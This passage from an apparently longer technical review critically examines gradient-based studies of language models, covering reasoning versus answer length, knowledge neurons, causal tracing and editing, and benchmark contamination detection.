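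On AQuA, the value-matrix MAD was almost the same for wrong answers without explanations (17.49) as for correct ones (17.32). Shuffling the detailed explanations more than doubled the MAD, from 0.64 to 1.35, and the gradients grew most in the first few layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the models can't connect a question to its answer without explicit reasoning, but can partly recognize a nonsensical explanation.

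The result for bare answers has a simpler explanation. The answer "(A)" probably consists of two brackets and a letter, and swapping answers changes only the letter. Even with one-word answers, an unexpected format can hide the model's preference for the right answer. Suppose a model gives most of its probability to full-sentence answers, leaving 0.02 for "yes", the right answer, and 0.01 for "no" (invented numbers). "Yes" is twice as likely as "no", but the derivatives at the output for the target word are −0.98 and −0.99, a difference of about 1 per cent. On StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the MAD was 12.07 for right answers and 12.21 for wrong ones, also a difference of about 1 per cent. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly would better test whether the model can link question and answer.

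Wrong answers didn't consistently have larger gradients. On ECQA, where the answers are words rather than letters, the MAD was 27.40 for right answers and 20.02 for wrong ones, the opposite of what the effort account predicts.

The result for detailed explanations is more consistent. Shuffling raised the value-matrix MAD of Qwen2-1.5B by a factor of 1.7 to 2.1 on all nine mathematics and commonsense datasets. The gradients seem to depend on whether a text is coherent, probably because a sentence is harder to predict when it doesn't follow from the one before.

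But the shuffled explanations also serve as a control for reasoning, since they contain no reasoning beyond single sentences. On AQuA, going from a wrong bare answer to a shuffled detailed explanation still lowered the MAD from 17.49 to 1.35, a factor of 13, while coherent explanations lowered it by a factor of 27. Most of the effect that Li and colleagues attribute to slow thinking therefore appears without any valid argument, and coherence accounts for roughly the remaining factor of two.

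Li and colleagues' tables show that gradients differ between correct and irrelevant responses on Wikipedia passages, but less than they do for detailed explanations. For popular articles in Qwen2-1.5B, irrelevant responses raised the value-matrix MAD from 1.63 to 2.17 at about 100 tokens, from 1.08 to 1.54 at 500 and from 0.84 to 1.25 at 1,000. These increases are 33 to 49 per cent, compared with about 70 to 110 per cent for detailed explanations. Li and colleagues say that gradients can't distinguish the two responses on Wikipedia passages, which would set recall apart from reasoning, but these figures show only a difference of degree. They also note that the sentences of an encyclopedia article depend less on one another than the steps of a calculation do.

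### How averaging shrinks the gradients of long answers

The gradient for an answer is the average of the gradients for its tokens. Suppose each token's gradient is the sum of a part that all tokens share, with norm s, and a part specific to the token. If the specific parts are independent, average to zero and have a mean squared norm of σ², then the expected squared norm for an answer of n tokens is

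norm² = s² + σ²/n.

With s = 1 and σ = 10, the gradient has a norm of √101, or about 10, for a one-token answer and √2, or about 1.4, for a 100-token answer. The norm falls by a factor of about seven even though the model, its knowledge and the typical token are the same.

Averaging can also flatten the profile across layers. Suppose s is 1 in both an early and a late layer, but σ is 50 in the early layer and 5 in the late one. For a one-token answer, the norms are about 50 and 5.1, a ratio of nearly 10. For a 500-token answer, they are about 2.4 and 1.0. The early layer's norm shrinks more because more of its gradient is specific to single tokens. A flatter profile for long explanations therefore doesn't show that reasoning spreads learning more evenly over the layers.

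A long answer can also dilute the gradient from the few tokens that state the final choice. In a detailed AQuA explanation, the three tokens of "(A)" would make up about half a per cent of the text. If only one token in 100 had a gradient, with norm 10, and the other 99 had none, the average would have a norm of 0.1. So the gradient from a bare answer measures the pull towards a letter, while the gradient from a detailed answer mostly measures the pull towards the wording of an explanation.

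Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) reported in *LESS* that training examples with longer completions tend to have smaller gradient norms. They attributed this to averaging over tokens and described it as a well-known problem. When they ranked examples by the dot product of gradients, short examples ranked highest, and models trained on the selected data did markedly worse.

The average completion length in their four datasets ranged from 31 tokens in FLAN V2 to 213 in Open Assistant. If the token-specific part dominated the norm, the typical Open Assistant example would have a gradient less than half as large as the typical FLAN example, regardless of content.

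The same issue arises in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts and receives a reward for correct answers. In *LearnAlign*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) repeat the finding that gradient norms fall with response length, citing *LESS* and another earlier study. Their training objective also averages over the tokens of each response. But they think that discarding the norm, as *LESS* does, loses information about how much the model could learn from a question. They replace it with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the model's attempts that are correct. This gives 0.25 for a question the model solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and 0 for one it always solves. For a given question, response length affects this value only if it changes the success rate.

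The formula may not accurately predict how fast the norm falls with length, because the tokens of an answer aren't independent. They share a topic, a style and a prompt, and each helps to predict the next. If tokens came in runs of five with almost the same gradient, a 100-token answer would have about the same norm as a 20-token one, which in the example is about 2.4 instead of 1.4. Xia and colleagues left a closer study of the relationship to later work.

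The formula also describes the ordinary norm, but Li and colleagues used the nuclear norm. Suppose each token contributes a gradient matrix with one nonzero singular value, 10, and no two tokens share a direction. The average of n such matrices has n singular values of 10/n. Its ordinary norm falls to 10/√n, but its nuclear norm stays at 10. In real models, the tokens' gradients overlap and each spreads over several directions, so the nuclear norm probably falls with length, but more slowly than the ordinary norm.

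### Does the Wikipedia comparison rule out length?

Li and colleagues tested whether length could account for the small gradients of the explanations. They compared gradients for the first 100, 500 or 1,000 tokens of popular Wikipedia articles, keeping paragraphs whole, and report that length did not affect the gradients' size or fluctuation. They infer that the explanations' gradients are small because of the detailed reasoning, not the number of tokens.

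The figures in their appendix don't support this. For Qwen2-1.5B, the value-matrix MAD was 1.63, 1.08 and 0.84 for Wikipedia passages that averaged 119, 499 and 976 tokens. That is a fall of almost half, and the MAD also fell for each of the other three attention matrices. The change is small next to the 27-fold fall on AQuA, which may be why it looked negligible in the plots. But the longest Wikipedia passages were only about eight times as long as the shortest, while the detailed AQuA answers were about 180 times as long as the bare ones. No Wikipedia passage was close to as short as three tokens, where averaging has its largest effect.

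We can roughly estimate how much length could explain. If we apply the formula above to the MAD and choose s and σ to match the shortest and longest Wikipedia passages, we get s = 0.66 and σ = 16.3. For the lengths of the three AQuA versions, the formula then predicts 9.4, 2.2 and 0.96, a tenfold fall, compared with measured values of 17.32, 2.36 and 0.64. These predictions could be well off, because the formula was derived for a different quantity and we apply it far below the lengths used to fit it. Still, the Wikipedia results are compatible with a large effect of length.

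Directly comparing texts of similar length is safer. The table lists the value-matrix MAD for Qwen2-1.5B on selected responses, in order of length.

| Response | Author of the text | Average tokens | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking, short explanation | dataset | 22 | 7.95 |
| ECQA, short explanation | dataset | 34 | 4.01 |
| AQuA, short explanation | dataset | 60 | 2.36 |
| GSM8K, short explanation | dataset | 101 | 0.99 |
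| Wikipedia passage | Wikipedia | 119 | 1.63 |
| MATH geometry, original solution | dataset | 444 | 1.03 |
| ECQA, detailed explanation | GPT-4o | 454 | 0.82 |
| Wikipedia passage | Wikipedia | 499 | 1.08 |
| AQuA, detailed explanation | GPT-4o | 547 | 0.64 |
| MATH geometry, detailed explanation | GPT-4o | 769 | 0.65 |
| Wikipedia passage | Wikipedia | 976 | 0.84 |

The length of a response seems to be a better guide to its gradients than whether it contains reasoning. The original solutions to the geometry problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, contain mathematical reasoning, but their MAD of 1.03 is almost the same as the 1.08 for 500-token Wikipedia passages, which consist of encyclopedic facts. The responses that Li and colleagues label as short explanations range from 0.99 to 7.95, and the shortest ones have the highest values.

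Length doesn't explain all the differences in MAD in the table. GSM8K's short explanations have a much lower MAD than Wikipedia passages of similar length, and between Sensemaking and GSM8K the MAD falls faster than even 1/n. At around 450 to 550 tokens, GPT-4o's explanations have a lower MAD than the Wikipedia text or the original geometry solutions.

### Explanations that are easy to predict

The most likely cause is predictability, since tokens to which the model assigns high probability produce small gradients whatever they are about. A detailed explanation introduces each step and repeats the question, the intermediate results and the conclusion. Once the text gives the speed as 600 metres divided by 40 seconds, "15 metres per second" is easy to predict, both the first time it appears and when it is repeated.

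Li and colleagues similarly suggest that detailed steps narrow the gaps between sentences, which makes each token more probable given the text before it and so reduces the loss and gradients. If that is correct, small gradients indicate that the text is easy to predict. A recipe or a legal notice could have equally small gradients without containing any reasoning.

The bare answers and detailed explanations differ in who wrote them, as well as in length and amount of reasoning. GPT-4o wrote all the detailed explanations, while the short ones came with the datasets. Language models trained on similar web text, and often on each other's output, probably predict one another's prose more easily than a terse human solution.

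The instruction-tuned models provide some evidence for an effect of style. On the original solutions to MATH algebra problems, the value-matrix MAD was 1.02 for Qwen2-1.5B and 1.16 for its instruction-tuned version. On GPT-4o's explanations of the same problems, it was 0.53 for both. On counting problems, instruction tuning raised it from 1.09 to 1.21 for the original solutions and from 0.58 to 0.60 for GPT-4o's. Both models were given the same texts, so the larger gradients on the original solutions must come from instruction tuning. Li and colleagues suggest that the short original solutions differ from the data used for instruction tuning. In that case, the gradients partly measure whether a solution is written in a familiar style.

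The detailed explanations weren't always correct, either. In one ECQA question, about what the ability to remember things is a sign of, the dataset's answer is "intelligence". GPT-4o's explanation, printed in the study as an example of a detailed response, goes through the options and chooses "recall". It is unclear how often this happened, but a fluent explanation can have small gradients even if its conclusion differs from the benchmark's answer.

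Familiarity also affects gradients when no reasoning is involved. The value-matrix MAD was 2.41 for Wikipedia's least-viewed articles and 1.63 for popular ones. The passages from the least-viewed articles were slightly shorter (98 tokens against 119), but the averaging formula would account for a difference of at most 10 per cent. Li and colleagues interpret the higher MAD as a sign that unpopular knowledge takes more effort to learn. They could be right, but obscure articles also contain more unusual names, which are hard to predict even when a model has learned the facts.

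### Counting directions as well as measuring size

In a follow-up, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, looked at the variety of directions in a gradient as well as its size. They used models of 1 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Their main new measure is the effective rank of a gradient matrix. It divides each singular value by the sum of all of them to give shares q_j, and then computes

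effective rank = exp(−Σ q_j ln q_j).

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the other three have 0.1 each, the effective rank is about 2.6. Doubling the whole gradient doubles the nuclear norm but doesn't change the effective rank, so effective rank doesn't simply repeat the older measure.

The researchers scored instruction data on four measures of quality: a difficulty rating from GPT-4o, the number of topics and tasks in the instruction, a reward model's score for the response, and a score for how much the instruction helps a model predict the response. For each measure, they compared the 200 highest-scoring examples with the 200 lowest. For reasoning data, they compared s1.1, a set of difficult mathematics problems, with the easier GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses for both. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the instruction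 datasets WizardLM and Magpie split by difficulty.

| Data | Nuclear norm, value matrices | Effective rank, value matrices | Effective rank, output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM, low difficulty | 6.8 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| WizardLM, high difficulty | 3.1 | 114.9 | 167.8 |
| Magpie, low difficulty | 3.1 | 102.7 | 151.7 |
| Magpie, high difficulty | 3.0 | 118.0 | 195.1 |
| GSM8K with DeepSeek-R1 responses | 2.4 | 126.7 | 263.1 |
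| s1.1 | 1.9 | 170.4 | 509.9 |

On Magpie, a fairly clean dataset, the nuclear norm barely separates easy from difficult examples, but the effective rank still does. Better data generally have smaller nuclear norms, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Magpie examples that scored higher on the prediction measure had larger value-matrix norms than the low-scoring ones (2.6 against 2.1). Their effective rank was still higher, at 83.6 against 77.3. The researchers interpret a high effective rank as a sign of richer learning, and think its high values on s1.1 link complex reasoning to diverse gradients.

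Length could also produce this pattern. In the earlier example, where every token contributed one new direction, averaging n tokens gave n equal singular values, so the effective rank was n. Real tokens share directions, but a response of several thousand tokens still has more chances to add new ones than a response of ten. Difficult problems usually need longer solutions, and selecting the examples with the highest and lowest scores doesn't control for length. An effective rank of about 20 for the easy WizardLM examples would fit very short responses, though a longer, repetitive text might give the same value. Length therefore still affects the effective rank, even though the gradient's overall scale does not.

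The gap in effective rank between s1.1 and GSM8K grew with model size. For the output matrices, the effective rank was 311.7 for s1.1 and 194.2 for GSM8K in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 509.9 and 263.1 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to the quality of reasoning. But larger models also have larger matrices, which can have higher effective ranks, so it is hard to tell from the raw gap whether sensitivity increased.

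Their other new measures are cosine similarities between gradients, either of two matrices in the same layer or of the same type of matrix in neighbouring layers. In the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, these stayed within about 0.004 of zero for every kind of data. The researchers conclude that similarity doesn't indicate data quality. The measure may not mean much, though, because it compares matrices entry by entry. Rotating the axes of an attention head's value vectors and undoing the rotation in the output matrix changes the cosine between the key and value gradients but not the model's behaviour. The researchers also compared only different matrices, so their result doesn't show whether two examples pull the same matrix in similar directions.

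The follow-up shows a correlation between gradients and existing scores for data quality. It doesn't test whether choosing training data by effective rank produces a better model, an omission the researchers call their main limitation.

### Separating reasoning from length

The easiest test would change the number of tokens in the loss while keeping the text, its writer and its reasoning the same. A researcher could give the model a full detailed explanation but compute the loss on only three randomly chosen tokens, repeating this for many draws. If the typical MAD rose from 0.64 towards the 17.32 of bare answers, averaging would explain most of the original difference. If it stayed near 0.64, the explanation's individual tokens would have small gradients, and the next thing to check would be how predictable they are.

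A different test would keep the target fixed and change the text before it. The loss would cover only the three tokens of the final answer, "(A)". Before the answer, the model would see either no explanation, the correct one, a shuffled one, or a text of the same length by the same writer that discusses the topic without solving the problem. A smaller gradient after the correct explanation would show that the explanation helps the model predict the answer, but the probability of "(A)" would already show this. To find something specific to reasoning, the researcher would have to compare cases in which the answer has the same probability and check whether the layers' gradients still differ.

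To test whether explanation itself affects the gradients, a researcher would need texts matched for length, writer and predictability. GPT-4o could write a 500-token solution to a problem about a train, a bridge and a signal post, and a 500-token description of the same objects that doesn't solve the problem. The researcher would then pair texts with similar token probabilities under the model being tested. Matching only the average loss wouldn't be quite enough, because a text with a few very surprising tokens can have the same average loss as one with many mildly surprising tokens, but a different gradient.

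Some of this may not require new gradient computations, because Li and colleagues said they would release the text and loss of every example in the fast-and-slow study, along with the ordinary and nuclear norms for each layer. A reasonable start would be to match Wikipedia passages with original mathematics solutions on length and loss. If the difference between their gradients disappeared, gradient size would offer no evidence of reasoning beyond what token count and loss already provide. If the difference remained in the same layers across several models, those layers would be good candidates for ablation.

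## Do gradients show where a model keeps the facts a benchmark asks for?

One way to look for a fact inside a model is to compute the gradient only on the words that state it and compare this with the gradient on ordinary text. *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models* (Fernandez, Bisk and Strubell, 2024) does this for two versions of GPT-2, with 110 and 770 million parameters, using two sets of fill-in-the-blank sentences. TempLAMA covers facts that change, such as the office Joe Biden holds, which was "President-elect" in 2020 and "President" in 2021. Entity Cloze By Date covers new entities, such as Hurricane Grace, which appears in the data for 2021.

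For each sentence, Fernandez and colleagues took the gradient of the loss on the missing phrase alone and computed its norm in the attention and feed-forward weights of each layer. They divided these norms by the average norms for 2,000 Wikipedia examples, where the loss covered the whole text. The ratio was between 4 and 15 in every layer of both models. It was highest in the early and middle layers, and higher for attention than for feed-forward weights. They conclude that the two kinds of knowledge are stored in different sets of weights.

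Dividing by the norm for ordinary text is sensible because it removes differences of scale between layers that have nothing to do with the facts. But the missing phrases are both shorter than the Wikipedia texts and hard to predict, which could together produce high ratios in every layer. Averaging over tokens shrinks the gradients of long texts. With the values used earlier (s = 1 and σ = 10), a three-token phrase has about five times the norm of a 500-token passage, even if the typical token is the same. As for difficulty, after training on Wikipedia text up to January 2019, the larger model gave the tokens of the 2020 TempLAMA answers a typical probability of about 1.6 per cent.

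A ratio that is high everywhere doesn't show where the model keeps a fact. The peaks in the early and middle layers are better evidence, but averaging can also change the shape of a profile. A fairer comparison would use other phrases from the same passages, with the same length and a similar probability under the model.

At most, the gradient shows where a small change to the weights would make the right words more likely. Even a clear peak in it wouldn't show where the model stores facts about Hurricane Grace, because the model had never been trained on text about the storm.

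Fernandez and colleagues then trained the models on each new year's Wikipedia edits, updating only the attention and feed-forward layers whose TempLAMA ratio was above average. The table shows the smaller model's perplexity on the missing phrases after training on the 2020 edits. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

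| Training on the 2020 edits | Familiar entities | New entities | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.26 | 62.59 | 80.51 |
| All layers | 64.13 | 72.42 | 83.39 |
| Selected layers | 57.75 | 65.08 | 74.55 |
| LoRA | 55.77 | 65.56 | 80.11 |
| LoRA, selected layers | 58.09 | 67.62 | 78.77 |

Training all the layers made the model worse on every test, and selecting layers reversed most of that loss. On new entities, though, the model still did worse than it did without training on the 2020 edits, while after the 2021 edits it did better, with a perplexity of 63.55 against 66.16. With LoRA, selecting layers helped on changed facts but hurt on the other two tests. The gains were smaller in the larger model, where perplexity on changed facts fell from 56.72 to 55.19.

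Freezing layers limits how much a model can forget, whichever layers they are. Another version of the method trained every layer but made the learning rate proportional to the ratio, so only the layer with the highest ratio kept the full rate. It did about as well as freezing on familiar and new entities, and somewhat worse on changed facts (77.58). Both versions train the model more gently, which could explain much of the gain. The main comparisons are with training all the layers at the full rate, so they don't show that gradients are a good way to choose which layers to train. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen layers would be a more informative comparison.

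### Weights that respond to statements and questions

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) used invented facts, so they knew what their models had learned in fine-tuning. They generated short biographies of 10,000 fictional people, giving each person's birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type. For half of the people, the models also trained on questions and answers, such as "What is the birth city of Meghan Charles?" The test questions were about the other half, whose details appeared in the training data only in their biographies.

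In two-stage training, a model learns the biographies first and then the questions, while in mixed training it sees both in random order. Llama-3.2-3B answered 74.7 per cent of the test questions after mixed training and 35.9 per cent after two-stage training, and Pythia-2.8B answered 49.5 and 10.6 per cent. Both kinds of training taught the models to complete the biographies, so the difference seems to be whether they can use those facts to answer questions.

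Zhang and colleagues suspected that mixed training makes the same weights serve both tasks. To find such weights, they introduced the cross-task gradient trace. During fine-tuning, they recorded every weight's gradients on examples about 20 people, multiplied each gradient by the learning rate at that step, and added up the results separately for biographies and questions. They counted a weight as shared if its sum ranked in the top 100 million for both. Shared weights made up less than 2 per cent of all weights. Mixed training produced 1.2 times as many of them as two-stage training in Llama, and 1.5 times as many in Pythia.

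The weights with the largest sums aren't necessarily the ones that changed the most, because Zhang and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, not plain gradient descent.

To test whether the models need these weights, Zhang and colleagues reset them to their pretrained values and left the other fine-tuned weights unchanged.

| Model and training | Accuracy before reset (%) | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
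|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mixed | 74.7 | 66.0 | 88% |
| Llama, two-stage | 35.9 | 6.7 | 19% |
| Pythia, mixed | 49.5 | 8.9 | 18% |
| Pythia, two-stage | 10.6 | 1.8 | 17% |

Resetting an equal number of random weights had almost no effect, so the traced weights do matter for answering the questions. The comparison between the two kinds of training is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues describe the Pythia results as consistent with those for Llama, and in both models, resetting the traced weights did lower accuracy by more points after mixed training. But as a share of its original accuracy, Pythia lost about the same amount after either kind of training. The evidence that mixed training makes a model depend much more on its shared weights therefore comes mainly from Llama.

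Resetting random weights is also a weak control, because fine-tuning probably changed most of them very little, so resetting them undoes little of the training. A stronger test would reset weights that ranked high for biographies or for questions but not for both. If the model kept its accuracy, that would show that the effect of resetting the shared weights depends on their being shared, and not only on how much training had changed them.

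Within the attention sublayers, over 60 per cent of Llama's shared weights were in the top 10 per cent of heads (counting each head's query, key, value and output matrices separately). Ablating these heads removed over 90 per cent of the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think the heads switch on recall, and they treat the feed-forward neurons as the model's knowledge base. They call this knowledge-base view a simplifying assumption, and it comes partly from earlier work on "knowledge neurons". If they are right, a large part of what the gradient trace found is used to retrieve facts that the model stores elsewhere.

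### Knowledge neurons

The term "knowledge neuron" comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* by Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021). A neuron here is one of the numbers in the expanded list inside a feed-forward sublayer. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons each. They used the gradient of the right answer's probability with respect to a neuron's activation, the value the neuron takes on a particular sentence. They didn't fine-tune the model or take gradients with respect to its weights.

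A gradient at the current activation would miss a saturated neuron, so they added up gradients along a path from zero. If a is the neuron's activation and P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron has the value x, the score is

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα.

In practice, they averaged the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points, which approximates the exact score. For example, the function min(1, x) is saturated at x = 3, so its gradient there is zero. On the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 for the first third and zero afterward, so the exact score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. The 20-point version gives 0.9.

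By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact score equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if only that neuron were set to zero. The method therefore estimates the effect of an ablation. It handles saturation but not redundancy, so if either of two neurons alone is enough to produce the right answer, both score zero.

Some high-scoring neurons might respond to the wording of a sentence rather than to the fact itself. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used an average of about nine phrasings of each fact. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. From these, they kept the neurons that appeared for about 70 per cent or more of the phrasings, and adjusted this threshold until each relation, such as "capital of", had an average of two to five neurons per fact.

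Across 27,738 facts, each fact had an average of 4.13 neurons, mostly in the top layers. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for pairs with different relations. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons chosen for their high activations had almost no effect.

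The threshold guarantees that the method finds about four neurons per fact, so this count doesn't show how many neurons a fact takes up. The fall in probability also results partly from the method, which selects neurons whose removal should lower it. The more informative findings are that neurons for different relations barely overlap and that the neurons respond to new text. On web sentences containing both the subject and the answer of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, the fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485, compared with 0.019 on sentences with only the subject.

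Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the output weights of these neurons. They subtracted the vector for the old answer and added eight times the vector for the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. So the neurons influence the answer, but editing them usually failed to produce the intended one.

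### Grammar has neurons too

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in whether a word such as "this" or "those" agrees with its noun. The method picked out the same neuron in BERT for every pair with "these" or "those", and a different neuron for 93 per cent of the pairs with "this" and 75 per cent with "that". Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely and most singular ones more likely.

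By the measures Niu and colleagues used, grammar was about as localized as facts, and its neurons were in the same top layers. Finding a handful of neurons for a history question therefore isn't evidence of anything specific to historical knowledge. The neurons could help choose the form of the answer or reflect which words often occur together. The plural neuron, for example, also affected "scattered", which is more common before plural nouns but doesn't require them. These results don't rule out that the model stores both facts and grammar in such neurons.

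Niu and colleagues also found that suppressing neurons rarely changed the model's choice. Zeroing the neurons for determiner-noun agreement reduced the share of correct choices by at most 5.2 percentage points, from 100 to 94.8 per cent. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on model and dataset.

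Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues that changes one feed-forward matrix. It produced the new answer in over 96 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, but the edits generalised poorly to related wording. After an edit that moved Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward weights store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

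This conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. If knowing a fact means being able to state it in both directions, the edited weights don't contain knowledge. But the model may have learned "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as separate associations, and the edit could have changed only one of them. The weights would still store something the model uses to answer a benchmark question, but only when the question is asked in certain ways.

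The low success rates are weaker evidence against storage, because a model can keep copies of a fact outside the few neurons that the method selects. Dai and colleagues had already described their edits as a proof of concept. They said that facts spread over more neurons would need larger interventions, and they expected that including more neurons would raise the success rate. That may be right, but an edit that needs more neurons is weaker evidence that the fact has a precise location.

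Later researchers have kept the basic approach but changed how they select neurons or what they look for. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends it to models that handle images and text. Suppressing the selected neurons reduced the target knowledge and left most other knowledge intact. Suppressing neurons chosen by a rival method did less harm to other knowledge, but also had less effect on the target. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses path-integrated gradients as its baseline for finding neurons, but argues that features, patterns of activity across many neurons, are a better unit for analysing knowledge.

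### Tracing a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the layer that stores a fact is the best place to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They located the facts with causal tracing, which uses activations rather than gradients. First, they added noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model could no longer give the right answer. For the Space Needle, this lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

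They then tested whether tracing finds the best place to edit by using ROME to change each fact at different layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at a layer and the success of editing it there was close to zero in most layers, and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

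This result is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success score was over 96 per cent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning one layer or five neighbouring layers with a limit on how far the weights could move, and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added only about 3 points even when they gave the model the same noisy sentences that tracing uses and trained it to produce the right answer.

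They suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contributed. They admit this is puzzling, because rearranging a transformer's layers usually ruins the model.

Gradients, like edits, concern the effect of changing weights. If edits at nearly every layer can replace an answer, the answer probably depends on weights throughout the model, and many layers could have sizeable gradients whether or not they store the fact. A large gradient may therefore be a better guide to where one could write a new fact than to where the old one is stored.

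Hase and colleagues credit tracing with showing that feed-forward outputs at the last token of the subject matter for recall, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. In their view, tracing shows where information about the fact appears while the model runs, which is a different question from where to intervene. The same reasoning weakens many claims about location, because researchers often support them by changing the suspected part and seeing the answer change. That shows the part can influence the answer, but other parts might be able to do the same.

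Niu and colleagues agree with much of this but reject the suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help to control it. They blame the narrow focus on feed-forward weights and want researchers to study whole circuits, including attention. Neither group tested models larger than 7 billion parameters, and both mostly used short sentences with a word or two missing. The results could differ for harder benchmark questions that require a model to combine facts.

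### Memorized test questions

Benchmark questions sometimes leak into the training data, and a model can then repeat an answer without being able to work it out. A small gradient norm can't show whether the model memorized an answer or worked it out, because the derivative at the output is equally small when the model is equally sure of either kind of answer. The gradients could still differ in direction or in how they spread over the layers.

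He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LogitTrace*, instead examined how a model's answer develops from layer to layer. They applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after every layer, as if the model had stopped there, and recorded the probability of each digit from 0 to 9 at the start of the answer. They suspected that a model reaches a memorized answer in earlier layers than one it has to work out. They then trained a small neural network to classify questions as leaked or clean from these probabilities and their changes between layers.

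The leaked examples were problems from two mathematics benchmarks, AIME 1983–2024 and MATH500, that the model could reproduce word for word when given only part of the text. The clean examples came from AIME 2025 and two other benchmarks. He and colleagues also rephrased the problems and translated them into French. The table shows the percentage of leaked problems that the classifier detected.

| Version of the problem | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
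|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 87.5 |
| Rephrased | 63.1 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 93.1 |
| French | 20.0 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 78.1 |

The detector wrongly flagged between 1.5 and 14.8 per cent of the clean problems. A detector that used only the loss on the text did worse on altered problems in most models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, this loss-only detector caught 87.6 per cent of the original problems, 29.2 per cent of the rephrased ones and 10.8 per cent of the French ones. A detector based on gradient size might well fail in the same way, since gradient size also depends on how predictable the text is.

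These percentages may be too favourable, because the leaked and clean problems come from different benchmarks. The classifier could have learned to detect differences in difficulty, topic or answer format. A model might also reach its answer early on an easy problem it has never seen. When He and colleagues ran the classifier on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, it labelled 94.9 per cent of them as seen, and the model was much more accurate on these than on the rest. Leakage could explain this, but so could a tendency to label easy questions as seen.

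They avoided this problem in another experiment by training a model on a set of test problems, using LoRA, and comparing the classifier's results on those problems before and after. The share it flagged rose from 2.2 per cent to as much as 45.1 per cent, so training on a problem does affect the signal. But the classifier still missed more than half of the problems, although the model had gone through them 32 times and could complete the wording of 78.5 per cent exactly. The classifier's failure to flag a question is therefore poor evidence that the question hasn't leaked.

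Further training can also make it harder to detect that a model has trained on test questions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that several detectors worked moderately to very well soon after a model had seen the questions, but less well after more training of another kind.

It may be more useful to change the question so that the leaked answer becomes wrong, for instance by replacing the numbers in a word problem. A model that still gives the old answer is almost certainly repeating it. If it gives a different wrong answer, it may have memorized the original, or the new numbers may have made the problem harder. To distinguish these explanations, the altered questions need testing on models that could not have seen the originals.

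## Can gradient scores show which abilities a benchmark needs?

A model may need several abilities to score well on a benchmark, even though people tend to describe the benchmark by only one. GSM8K is a mathematics benchmark, for example, but its problems are short stories that the model also has to read correctly. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each benchmark depends on different abilities. They used gradients to pick out the weights that seemed to matter most for an ability, set those weights to zero, and recorded how far the model's score fell on each benchmark.

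The ablation makes this stronger evidence than gradients alone, because a lower score shows that the model depended on the zeroed weights. But those weights may not serve the ability the researchers had in mind.

### Ten abilities and ten damaged models

Kim and colleagues based their list of ten abilities on psychology's Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which treats human abilities as separate but correlated. Seven of the ten are kinds of reasoning: analogical, commonsense (including causal), deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal. The others are recalling details from a passage in the prompt, recalling facts learned earlier, and understanding relationships between people or things.

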